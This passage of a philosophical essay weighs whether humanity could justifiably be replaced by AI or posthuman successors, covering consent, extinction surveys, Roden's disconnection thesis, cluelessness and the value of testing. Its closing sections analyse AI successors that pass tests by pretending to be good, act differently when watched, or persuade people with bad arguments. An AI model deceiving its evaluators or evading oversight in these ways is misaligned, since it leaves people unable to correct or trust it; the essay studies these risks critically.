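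Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object that Finneron-Burns and Frick both assume merely possible people can't be harmed by not existing. They find nothing in either theory that rules out future people having a claim to exist. If they are right, humans who would never be born might have a complaint against even voluntary extinction. But if humans stayed, possible successors could also complain about not existing, and in the example there are five times as many of them.

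### What the last generation would lose

Even if only existing people can have a complaint, they might have one about voluntary extinction. Torres suggests that extinction could cause a kind of suffering that other disasters don't. People in trouble often comfort one another by saying that it isn't the end of the world, but the last humans wouldn't have that comfort.

Besides his imaginary catastrophe 30 days after one's death, Scheffler discusses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile. The infertility shortens nobody's life, and people lose only future strangers they would never have met. Scheffler still finds it plausible that they would sink into apathy and despair.

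His example may exaggerate the harm of a voluntary extinction, since the people in the novel had no choice. Couples who decide against having children don't usually feel as infertile couples do. But a peaceful extinction would take a century or more, and many people alive towards the end would have been small children when the others decided. A woman born in the final year of births would grow up with hardly any younger people because of an agreement she had no part in.

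Benatar wants humanity to end, but he thinks the last people might be so miserable that it could be justifiable to have some more children to ease the decline. He calls this "phased extinction".

Successors would remove some of the misery, because kind machines could grow food, repair the water supply and nurse the last humans in old age. Replacement is therefore better for the last generation than extinction with nobody left to help. But some people might still wish they had grandchildren, even if machines learned the songs they would have taught them.

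### Who could consent for a species

People can decide not to have children of their own, but they can't make that decision for everyone else. If 90 members of a choir of 100 want to stop singing, they are entitled to resign but not to close the choir, and the other ten may go on singing.

The same is true of humanity, and very few people would have to refuse. Torres reports that a population may need as few as 150 people or as many as 40,000 to have enough genetic diversity to survive. Even the higher figure is about one in every 205,000 people alive today. If that many people kept having children and could live together, *Homo sapiens* might continue. Advocates of replacement would then have to either let humanity continue or force these people to stop having children, which would make replacement involuntary.

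A referendum wouldn't solve the problem of consent. Majorities can reasonably decide which side of the road people drive on because everyone has to use the same side, but people don't all have to make the same choice about having children. The losing side in an ordinary vote can also try again a few years later, whereas extinction would be permanent.

The refusers might have a different complaint, that the others' choice had left them with closed schools and no doctors. Most people don't think they have a duty to have children so that their neighbours' school can stay open. But a majority planning to disappear would probably owe the rest some help with the transition, and a successor with plenty of resources could provide it.

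Consent also has to be informed and free. A patient who agrees to an operation because the surgeon lied about the risks hasn't consented to it. Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone to stop having children. An equivalence theorist would presumably have no objection if it used good arguments and no coercion. But an AI that could persuade everyone might succeed just as easily with bad arguments, and a successor that wanted the Earth would have a motive to use them.

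The people developing AI haven't obtained anything like this consent, even for the risks they are taking now. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that if he weren't involved, he would ask why these people get to decide what happens to him (quoted in Torres 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*).

### What people think about extinction

Surveys can't substitute for consent, but they can show whether people are anywhere near agreement. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) found that 78% of 183 Americans surveyed said human extinction would be bad. They then tested Parfit's expectation that most people would disagree with him about near-extinction and extinction.

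They asked 1,251 British participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Participants who ranked them in that order, as most did, then said which difference was greater, the one between no deaths and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. Choosing the difference between 80% and 100% means regarding extinction as uniquely bad. Other participants saw altered versions of the question, and the researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The table gives the share who regarded extinction as uniquely bad:

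| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, and the text mentions the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but any survivors' descendants will live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

In the original version, most participants seem to have thought mainly about the victims. When the catastrophe caused infertility and killed nobody, more British participants cared about the end of the species as such. The increase among Americans was smaller and could have been due to chance. The infertility version is the closest of the five to a dying-extinction, though nobody in it chose to be infertile.

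The utopia has no wars, crime or sadness, much like the future that advocates of replacement promise. But its inhabitants are human, and Schubert and colleagues told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever. The results therefore don't show whether people minded the loss of humans themselves or the loss of their happiness and culture. To find out, researchers could add an outcome in which humans die out and equally happy artificial beings carry on with their science and music.

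In a separate group of 71 people whose main cause was preventing existential catastrophes, 86% of those who gave the usual ranking regarded extinction as uniquely bad even in the original version. People who think about extinction a lot may have noticed something others overlook, or people who already held this view may have been more likely to take up the cause.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found similar attitudes in China and the United States. In three samples, 66% to 70% of participants said that extinction within a century would be bad, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said it would be neither. Most participants had imagined a painful catastrophe. They rated extinction as worse if it was painful, but on average they thought it bad even without suffering, which suggests that many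 of them don't hold an equivalence view.

The reasons survey respondents endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and the failure to protect future generations. A successor might preserve that progress. Whether it would count as a future generation depends on how broadly people define "humanity", and the survey asked only about human extinction.

In a nationally representative survey of American adults in 2023, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI (Anthis and Ladak 2024, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*). People who would ban such beings are unlikely to want them as successors. Yet 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, so some people may want to protect artificial minds if they exist but still prefer that nobody create them. Opinions may have changed since 2023, and the survey did not ask directly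 about replacement by AI.

### Sharing the Earth

If successors can do so much more with the same resources, they may not need all of them. Suppose they and humans divided the Earth in the earlier example, where it could support either 10 billion humans or 50 billion successors:

| Humans' share of resources | Humans | Successors | Total welfare | Compared with full replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
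| 0% | None | 50 billion | 400 billion | 100% |
| 5% | 0.5 billion | 47.5 billion | 382.5 billion | 96% |
| 50% | 5 billion | 25 billion | 225 billion | 56% |
| 82% | 8.2 billion | 9 billion | 113 billion | 28% |
| 100% | 10 billion | None | 50 billion | 12.5% |

Leaving humans 5% of the resources would preserve about 96% of the value of full replacement. So even someone who accepts the total view and is certain that the successors are conscious would see very little added value in humanity's complete disappearance. Shiller's suggestion of a token human population fits these figures well.

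Coexistence on these terms would still greatly reduce the human population, because a 5% share would support only 500 million people, about a sixteenth of the number alive today. Leaving enough for everyone now alive would give up nearly three-quarters of the possible value. But a voluntary replacement would also have to support existing people while their numbers slowly fell, so the two plans could be the same for generations. They would differ only once the population reached 500 million, when replacement would require those people to stop having children too.

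That last step would raise the total from 382.5 billion units to 400 billion, a gain of less than 5%. A strict total utilitarian would still want it, because the total would be higher. Almost anyone else could refuse, because a slight partiality for humanity, Cohen's reason to keep valuable things, or the wishes of the 500 million might each outweigh so small a gain.

Shulman and Bostrom make a similar point with a more extreme division. They compare giving all resources to digital minds with giving them 99.99% and humans 0.01%. A total utilitarian should find the second division nearly as good as the first. Humans might also be well off under it if the economy became vastly richer, but without that growth their share in the example would support only a million people.

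Coexistence might not last. In 1868 the United States recognised the Black Hills as Lakota land by treaty, and in 1877, after prospectors had found gold there, it took the hills. Humans living beside much more powerful successors would likewise depend on them to keep their agreements. But a successor that would drive out a small human community for a gain of less than 5% doesn't sound much kinder than humans. If it was better than humans, they would have less to fear from sharing the Earth with it.

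The remaining humans might still be cruel to animals and to one another, as an advocate of replacement could object, but 500 million people would do less harm than eight billion. The successors could also forbid factory farming, as governments now forbid slavery, without making humans extinct.

### Successors only as a last resort

Lavazza and Vilaça propose preparing successors for a future in which no humans are left because Earth has become uninhabitable for all carbon-based life. They suggest giving an AI system as much knowledge as possible and teaching it to behave as humans do at their best, rather than uploading anyone's mind, which they think would be difficult.

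Torres cites work by Vilaça and Lavazza while objecting to what Torres calls "digital eugenics". Vilaça rightly replies that the label doesn't fit, because he and Lavazza never argued for ending humanity or doing away with biology. They asked only what could carry on human value if extinction was already unavoidable.

In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler worries that the plan accepts extinction too quickly and that the effort would be better spent on preventing it. But he answers that having no plan in case prevention fails would be irresponsible. How to divide effort between prevention and the plan depends on how likely extinction is and how hard it would be to reduce the risk.

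Erler's objection about hostile AI is harder to answer. A superintelligence that had wiped out humanity might stop the successors from taking over, perhaps because it wanted the computers they would run on. Lavazza and Vilaça respond that a network of successors might already be in place and able to resist. Erler points out that if people could build friendly AI strong enough to resist, it could presumably have saved the humans as well. Successors would therefore be more useful as insurance against runaway climate change or a deadly pandemic than against AI.

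Erler and the philosopher Walter Glannon question whether the insurance would be worth much if the successors weren't conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça reply to Glannon that such machines could still bear witness to what humans had done. They could also try to bring conscious life back, either by developing conscious machines or by recreating the natural processes that produced it on Earth. Bearing witness seems to have little value if the witness is aware of nothing. The hope of restoring conscious life is a much stronger reason to have such machines, just as a seed bank is worth having even though the seeds feel nothing.

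Glannon also asks whether successors that always made the right decision would lack the "freedom to fall" that Harris valued, and whether that would make them superior to fallible humans. Lavazza and Vilaça don't expect them to be infallible. The successors would need some freedom to cope with a changing environment, so nobody could predict how their society would develop. They might begin without some of humanity's selfish and aggressive tendencies and still end up with a bad society.

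Lavazza and Vilaça agree with Glannon that machine learning can't guarantee successors much better than humans, because it would have to work with human ideas of what is good. The lack of a guarantee matters little if successors are meant as insurance against human extinction, but far more if they are meant to replace a humanity that could have survived.

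## Whether betterness can be judged in advance

Lavazza and Vilaça accept that nobody could guarantee a successor much better than humans. People make most big decisions without a guarantee, so an advocate of replacement might ask only for good grounds to expect an improvement. A sceptic can argue that nobody could have even those:

1. If people replace humanity because its successor would be better, they need good reason to believe this beforehand.
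2. To have such a reason, they need to know roughly what the successor would be like and how it would behave over a very long time.
3. Nobody can know that before the successor exists.
4. So nobody can justify replacing humanity on the ground that its successor would be better.

Step 1 is hard to reject when a decision is irreversible. If a doctor put an untested drug in a town's water and it happened to cure people, she would still have acted wrongly. Most of the dispute is about step 3.

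### Roden's disconnection thesis

The philosopher David Roden argues in *Posthuman Life* (2014) that humans can't anticipate how posthumans would assess the world. He had set out the book's central idea in *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), an essay on what it would take for something to leave the human world.

He calls the human world the "Wide Human" and defines it as a network of people and the things that work with them, such as languages, cities, farm animals and phones. It includes anything that both depends on the network and contributes to it, even a toothbrush, so it covers far more than "humanity" in the broad sense.

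A "wide descendant" is anything that results, directly or through many steps, from a technical process that some part of the network started. A genetically altered baby, an uploaded mind and a robot designed by other robots would all qualify. A wide descendant becomes posthuman when technical changes allow it to function and reproduce outside the network, which Roden calls going "feral". All of its descendants are posthuman too.

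In *Disconnection at the Limit* (2018), Roden adds that only agents can disconnect, since otherwise a phone would become posthuman when its owner threw it away. Present AI systems don't qualify as posthuman either, because they depend on people to run power stations and chip factories.

This definition leaves open whether posthumans would be clever, kind or conscious. Roden avoids Bostrom's definition, which requires a greatly improved capacity, because some posthumans might gain one ability and lose another. His example is the Borg in *Star Trek*, a powerful collective whose individual members can no longer think for themselves.

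Roden's account of disconnection bears on replacement because a successor that outlived humanity would have to manage without humans. He gives several reasons why nobody could know beforehand what disconnected beings would be like. Very different technologies might produce them, so nobody could work out their nature from the definition. Nobody can be sure that a new technology is feasible until someone has built a working prototype. And disconnection would probably be "diachronically emergent", meaning that it would result from a process whose outcome nobody could infer from its starting point without letting it run.

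The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, is an example of such a process. Often the only way to find out what a pattern will do is to run it. Once people have seen the result, they can predict what the same pattern will do next time. Likewise, Roden thinks people could predict later disconnections of a kind they had already observed, so they would know least about the first.

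He suggests that posthumans might communicate through shared thoughts that aren't in language, and lose the ability to form beliefs that a sentence could express. They might also have experiences but no sense of being a self, so that none of them could think of its life as going well or badly. Human moral theories that rely on welfare or personal autonomy would then be hard to apply.

Roden offers these as possibilities, not forecasts. Shiller could reply that the successors he has in mind would be less mysterious because designers would choose their traits. That reply is fair for a close copy of a human mind but much weaker for the varied beings he prefers.

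### Making posthumans in order to judge them

Roden thinks this ignorance creates a dilemma. People's technology might produce posthumans, and the result could be wonderful or terrible, so people seem to have a duty to assess it, but they may be unable to. They could ignore the possibility of posthumans and consider only the effects on humans, but he calls that irresponsible.

Roden illustrates the stakes with Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which trading programs without personal consciousness run an economy too fast for people to take part in. The programs pulverise inhabited planets to put the material to more productive use. A novelist can stipulate that such a future is dreadful, but people facing real posthumans might find it much harder to judge. He adds that they couldn't simply assume that a world with posthumans and no humans would be worse than one with humans and no posthumans.

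Roden responds to this problem by denying that posthumans would be impossible to understand in principle. Disconnection might happen gradually, and some beings might be able to think in both human and posthuman ways and so act as interpreters. People could then assess posthumans after meeting them. Roden concludes that, since people have an interest in making this assessment, they also have an interest in creating posthumans or becoming posthuman where this is likely to help them understand.

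The interest may be real, but the reasons against acting on it could be much stronger. The only sure way to learn what a new virus would do to a city is to release it there, and nobody thinks the knowledge would justify that. Roden's conclusion also doesn't justify replacing humanity. Someone could accept it and help create a few hundred posthumans, but refuse to give them the Earth before seeing how they turned out.

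Roden's own definition creates a problem for even a small experiment. A being that relied on a laboratory for power and repairs would still belong to the Wide Human, so researchers would be studying it before it had disconnected. Once it could survive without them, they might no longer be able to stop it.

Roden considers the objection that the risk of disaster should make people hold back. The strictest form of this precautionary principle forbids any technology whose long-term effects are uncertain. He replies that it would forbid almost every decision, including the decision to give up a technology. A more moderate form requires reasonable evidence of harm before people take precautions. Roden argues that this evidence would appear only when a technology was close to causing disconnection. He gives the example of Frege and Boole, whose nineteenth-century work on logic later contributed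 to programming languages, which nobody at the time could have predicted. So he thinks moderate caution is compatible with trying to create posthumans.

The review of *Posthuman Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reaches a gloomier conclusion, that people may recognise the transition to posthumanity only after it has happened. This point and Roden's reply both concern technologies with unforeseen effects. A deliberate plan to end humanity and leave the planet to machines is obviously dangerous from the start, so Roden's reply gives little reason to exempt it from precaution.

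### Criticisms of Roden

In *The King of Weird Futures* (Utopia or Dystopia, 2015), Rick Searle doubts that the strangest beings would come from outside the human network. Animals on remote islands evolve into new species because they are isolated, but technology now develops quickly and all over the world at once. Searle therefore expects the most radical changes to come from inside the network, which has far more resources. In a comment on the review, Roden expressed some sympathy with this criticism and called Searle's point about the origin of weirdness "extremely well made".

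If Searle is right, humans and their technology might change together until nobody counted as human, without anything ever disconnecting. People could then judge each small change as it came, but they would be changing too. A series of steps that each generation found acceptable could end somewhere the first generation would have hated.

Other critics think there are limits to how strange an agent could be. Daryl Wennemann, whom Roden discusses in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, holds that an agent must be able to justify its actions by reasons and norms that it shares with a community. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a creature can have beliefs only if it understands that beliefs can be mistaken, and that this understanding requires a language in which to attribute true and false beliefs to others. On these views, posthumans would have to be social and would probably need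 language, however odd their bodies were.

Roden answers that accounts of this kind explain thought by shared practices, and that the best explanation of a practice is that it is something a competent interpreter would recognise as one. But this doesn't explain who counts as a competent interpreter. If only someone who thinks like a human counts, the theory assumes that all agents resemble humans instead of proving it.

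Even if Roden is wrong about this, the limits don't help an advocate of replacement much. Knowing that a successor could explain itself wouldn't show that it would behave well, since torturers also have languages, communities and reasons for what they do.

The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also complains that Roden says too little about the difference between an agent and a moral agent, and that he treats morality mainly as reflection and deliberation, leaving out motivation and emotion.

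By 2018 Roden had conceded that the disconnection thesis provides no criteria for telling when a disconnection has occurred. This weakens his earlier solution, which was to assess posthumans once they had disconnected, because people can't be confident of doing that if they can't recognise the event. He still holds that the only way to evaluate posthumans is to bring them about, but he now stresses that this would change who gets to decide. A debate about whether to become posthuman might end with participants and standards that nobody had agreed on at the beginning.

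Roden doubts that anyone can know the facts about posthumans. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman*, instead argues that nobody can adequately justify the claim that posthumanity would be more beneficial, since this would require values with some claim to be universal. He concludes that the concept of posthumanity has no moral force. But people may still be able to judge a successor by values they already hold, if they know what it would do.

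### Transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul has raised a similar problem about ordinary life. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines that you can become a vampire but can never change back. Your friends, who have already done it, tell you that it is marvellous but that you can't understand what it is like while you are still human.

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches you something you could learn only by having that kind of experience, and personally transformative if it changes what you care about most. Becoming a vampire would do both, and Paul thinks having a first child often does too. People usually make big choices by imagining how each future would be for them and choosing the one they prefer. That method fails if you can't imagine one of the futures and don't know what you will prefer when you get there.

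She suggests that people can instead choose based on whether they want to discover what the new life is like. You could become a vampire for that reason without knowing whether you would enjoy it.

In Paul's examples, the person who makes the choice also has the experience. Humans who built a successor wouldn't become it, so they could plan their own lives without knowing what it was like to be the successor. They would still need to know whether its life went well and how it treated others, but outsiders can sometimes tell such things, as a vet can tell that a dog with a broken leg is in pain.

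The problem applies more directly if humans alter themselves. Someone who agreed to take on a new kind of mind would be in much the same position as someone choosing to become a vampire. If the alteration were gradual, though, descendants would have most of the experience, so each generation would still be choosing largely for others.

In another way, choosing a successor is harder than choosing to be a parent. Someone thinking of having a child can talk to parents or read studies of their happiness, even if Paul is right that this can't fully tell them what parenthood would be like for them. Before the first successor existed, there would be none to ask. Later testimony might not help much either, because successors' approval could be a product of how they were made, just as the vampires' enthusiasm could be a side effect of the bite.

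Paul's suggestion about discovery doesn't carry over to replacing humanity. People may risk their own futures out of curiosity, but that doesn't entitle them to risk everyone else's. And if humanity ended, its successors would make the discovery, rather than the people who had wanted to know.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

Lenman, who later argued that extinction is hard to condemn from an impersonal point of view, asked in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) whether anyone can judge acts by their consequences. He imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. It looks like a good deed, but one of her distant descendants is Adolf Hitler. Most acts that affect who has children, and when, will alter who exists centuries later. Lenman concludes that the consequences people can see are a tiny part of the total, and that consequentialism therefore gives them very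 little guidance.

Hilary Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that some cases are less troubling than this suggests. If you help someone across the road, the delay might lead to the birth of a tyrant a thousand years from now, but so might refusing to help. You have no more reason to expect the tyrant from one choice than from the other, so you can set the possibility aside.

Greaves is more worried about cases in which people have real reasons to expect both good and bad distant effects and no good way to weigh them against each other. For example, giving money to save children's lives might change a country's population size, which could help its economy or harm its environment for generations.

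Replacing humanity is a case of this second kind. A gentle successor might avoid ten thousand years of war, or it might be unable to defend itself against something worse. There are reasons to expect each result, so the possibilities don't simply cancel out.

However, cluelessness doesn't favour humanity, because someone who can't estimate the long-run effects of replacement can't estimate the long-run effects of refusing it either. This is a problem for anyone who would settle the question entirely by outcomes. The objection that replacement would kill someone or override someone's refusal doesn't require a forecast.

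### A successor that changes

Even if designers could know that their successor was kind when they made it, they would still have to ask whether it would stay kind. Parents of a kind five-year-old can't predict how he will treat his employees at fifty, and a civilisation could have much longer to change than a person.

Competition could change a population of successors even if every designer had done a perfect job. Suppose one successor in a million is willing to cheat the others, its copies inherit this trait, and cheating lets it make 5% more copies per generation than an honest successor. The ratio of cheats to honest successors would grow by 5% each generation, and cheats would become the majority after 284 generations. If one in a hundred had been a cheat at the start, this would have taken 95 generations, so making cheats 10,000 times rarer only triples the delay.

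Humans would take about 7,100 years to go through 284 generations, at 25 years each. Digital minds that copied themselves once a week would take five and a half years.

Selection doesn't have to favour cheats. If honest successors refused to deal with them, cheats might make fewer copies than everyone else and die out. Digital minds might also be able to check that each copy matched the original exactly, which human parents can't do. But somebody would have to enforce the refusals and the checks, and the enforcers could become corrupt too.

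Competition can also make conduct worse without changing anyone's character. A factory owner who pays to clean up her waste may lose her customers to a rival who dumps his in the river, and she may go out of business however kind she is.

A good successor would have a reason to protect its own values, since it wouldn't want to become cruel, but it's less clear whether it could protect them. Roden describes an imaginary "hyperplastic" agent, which can make arbitrarily fine changes to its own structure without losing the ability to make more. If nobody can work out mental facts from physical ones, this agent couldn't tell what it would want after changing itself. Roden says that such flexibility may be impossible in a world like ours. But a successor that often redesigned itself might have a milder version of the same problem, in which case we could put little trust in its promise to stay kind.

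Buhler (2023) is more optimistic about forecasting. He calls it ill-informed to think future values are unpredictable, and proposes studying how values have changed in the past and what selection pressures might act on them, particularly in space colonisation. This research could show which arrangements would keep a successor's values stable. But past changes in values all happened among humans, so they are better evidence about altered humans than about new kinds of mind.

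### What people can compare despite their ignorance

An advocate of replacement can answer that humanity's own future is also unknown. Searle makes a similar point against the biologist Edward O. Wilson, who hoped to keep humanity genetically much as it is. Searle thinks humanity is very unlikely to stay that way for thousands or tens of thousands of years. If he is right, then even without replacement, our descendants may be as strange to us as a successor would be.

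This is a good answer to anyone who thinks refusing replacement is the safe choice, but it doesn't give people a reason to choose replacement. If they knew nothing about either future, they would have no grounds for calling the successors' future better, and the losses to people alive now would count against replacement. They also know something about humans, who have survived for about 300,000 years and looked after most of their children. That record is less reassuring than it sounds, because nearly all of it predates 1945, when humans first had nuclear weapons.

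People also seem able to make some comparisons without knowing what it is like to be a posthuman. They can judge, for example, that a world with less torture is better, other things being equal. Searle argues that people should draw on history when deciding which posthumans to allow, and that posthumans should at least suffer less than humans do.

This answers the worry that human values can't apply to a successor at all, but it doesn't show how much torture there would be. We can be sure that a house is better off without a fire and not know whether it will burn down. A successor might also bring little torture but be bad in other ways, as an empty planet would be.

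Hopster (2022) argues in *Future value change* that speculation about how values may change should focus on realistic possibilities, because the range of conceivable ones is vast. A designer of posthuman successors may therefore not need to rule out every conceivable danger. But someone proposing to end humanity would need to show that the serious ones had been considered, and it may be unclear which dangers are realistic for an unprecedented kind of mind.

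### The value of waiting

People could learn more about successors by testing them before letting them replace anyone. This testing may be very valuable, depending on what can go wrong.

Suppose a successor has a 0.7 chance of being better than humanity and a 0.3 chance of being worse. Replacing humanity scores +100 if the successor is better and −200 if it is worse, while keeping humanity scores 0. The expected value of replacing humanity now is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = +10, so replacing humanity looks slightly better than keeping it.

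Now suppose that people can wait and test the successor first. The delay reduces the expected value by 5, perhaps because people go on suffering from problems that a good successor would have avoided. The test passes every good successor and fails 80% of bad ones. People replace humanity if the successor passes, but not if it fails. The chance of accepting a bad successor falls from 0.3 to 0.06, so the expected value is 0.7 × 100 − 0.06 × 200 − 5 = +53.

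| Share of bad successors caught | Expected value of waiting |
|---|---|
| 0% | +5 |
| 8.3% | +10 |
| 50% | +35 |
| 80% | +53 |
| 100% | +65 |

Waiting for even a poor test is better than immediate replacement, provided the test catches at least about 8% of bad successors. With the 80% test, waiting is better unless the delay loses at least 48 in value. Wrongly rejecting good successors matters less. If the test also rejected half of them, waiting would still be worth +18.

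Testing first helps because humans who keep the Earth can still hand it over in a century, while a bad successor is unlikely to give it back. If people could undo a bad replacement quickly and limit the loss to 20, replacing humanity at once would be worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = +64, and the test would not be worth doing. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a similar argument in 1974 about developing wild land. They argued that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when people can't reverse the decision and may learn more later.

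People can have good reason to wait even when they don't know enough to say whether they should replace humanity now. They might not be able to know that the chance of a good successor is 0.7, and a small error could reverse the result, because immediate replacement has a positive expected value only if the chance is above two-thirds. Suppose all anyone can say is that the chance lies between 0.5 and 0.8. The expected value would then be between −50 and +40 for replacement now, and between +25 and +67 for waiting for the 80% test. Waiting would be better than both immediate replacement and permanent refusal at every point in that range.

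The scores still leave out consent, killing and any reason to favour humanity. They also rest on the assumption that waiting is fairly safe. If humanity were likely to destroy itself during the test, the loss from delay could be far greater than 5.

### What the test could be

A test would have to cover the circumstances in which good behaviour is hardest. Researchers could put a small population of successors in an environment with too little energy, a rival group and weaker creatures that the successors had nothing to gain from treating well. They could let many generations pass to see whether the population stayed kind under competition, and then allow it to govern a limited territory. If anything went wrong, people could stop the test before the next stage.

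Researchers would need evidence about how a successor's mind worked as well as how it behaved. Faggella's worthy successor has to be conscious, for example, and a machine could share its food generously without feeling anything.

The early successors might also be persons, in which case researchers couldn't ethically starve them for an experiment or switch them off for failing it. A simulated famine would be just as cruel if the hunger felt real. The most informative tests might therefore be wrong to carry out, unless researchers first found a way to study the successors' reactions without making them suffer.

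Even a long series of trials cannot test how a successor would behave once humans could no longer take back the power they had given it. During the trials they still could, so the successor would have a reason to behave well whatever its values were. Similarly, a butler may be honest for 30 years because his employer counts the silver, so his record is weak evidence of what he would do if he owned the house and nobody could dismiss him.

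A bad successor that wanted the Earth would have a strong motive to pass any test of whether it was better than humanity. Understanding people well would help it tell them what they hoped to hear. AI developers already have to allow for models that behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

Deception can also make a test's success rate misleading. Suppose the 0.3 chance of a bad successor is made up of a 0.2 chance of an obviously flawed one and a 0.1 chance of a skilful pretender. A test that caught every obvious failure and no pretenders would catch two-thirds of bad successors, and waiting for it would be worth +45. But a mind that can fool its examiners may also be able to do more harm. If a pretender scored −1,000 instead of −200, waiting for this test and acting on it would be worth 70 − 100 − 5 = −35. Replacing humanity immediately would be worth −70, so the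 best choice would be to keep humanity.

Repeating the test might not help. Two tests that each caught 80% of bad successors would together catch 96% if their mistakes were independent. But a successor that was pretending to be good and understood the first test would probably understand the second, so researchers would need tests that failed for different reasons, such as behavioural trials and direct inspection of the successor's mind.

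Engineers could also create pretenders by accident. If they kept changing a design until it passed the test, they would be selecting for passing, whether or not the design was good. Suppose 10 of 1,000 designs are good, and the test passes all 10 and rejects 80% of the other 990. Then 198 bad designs also pass, and a design that passes has only about a 1 in 21 chance of being good.

Human rulers are also hard to judge before they have power. A general may respect the courts until he controls the army. Democracies have no perfect test of character, so they divide power, limit terms of office and keep the means to remove leaders who turn out badly. People could use similar safeguards with successors while both shared the Earth, but after a full replacement no humans would be left to use them.
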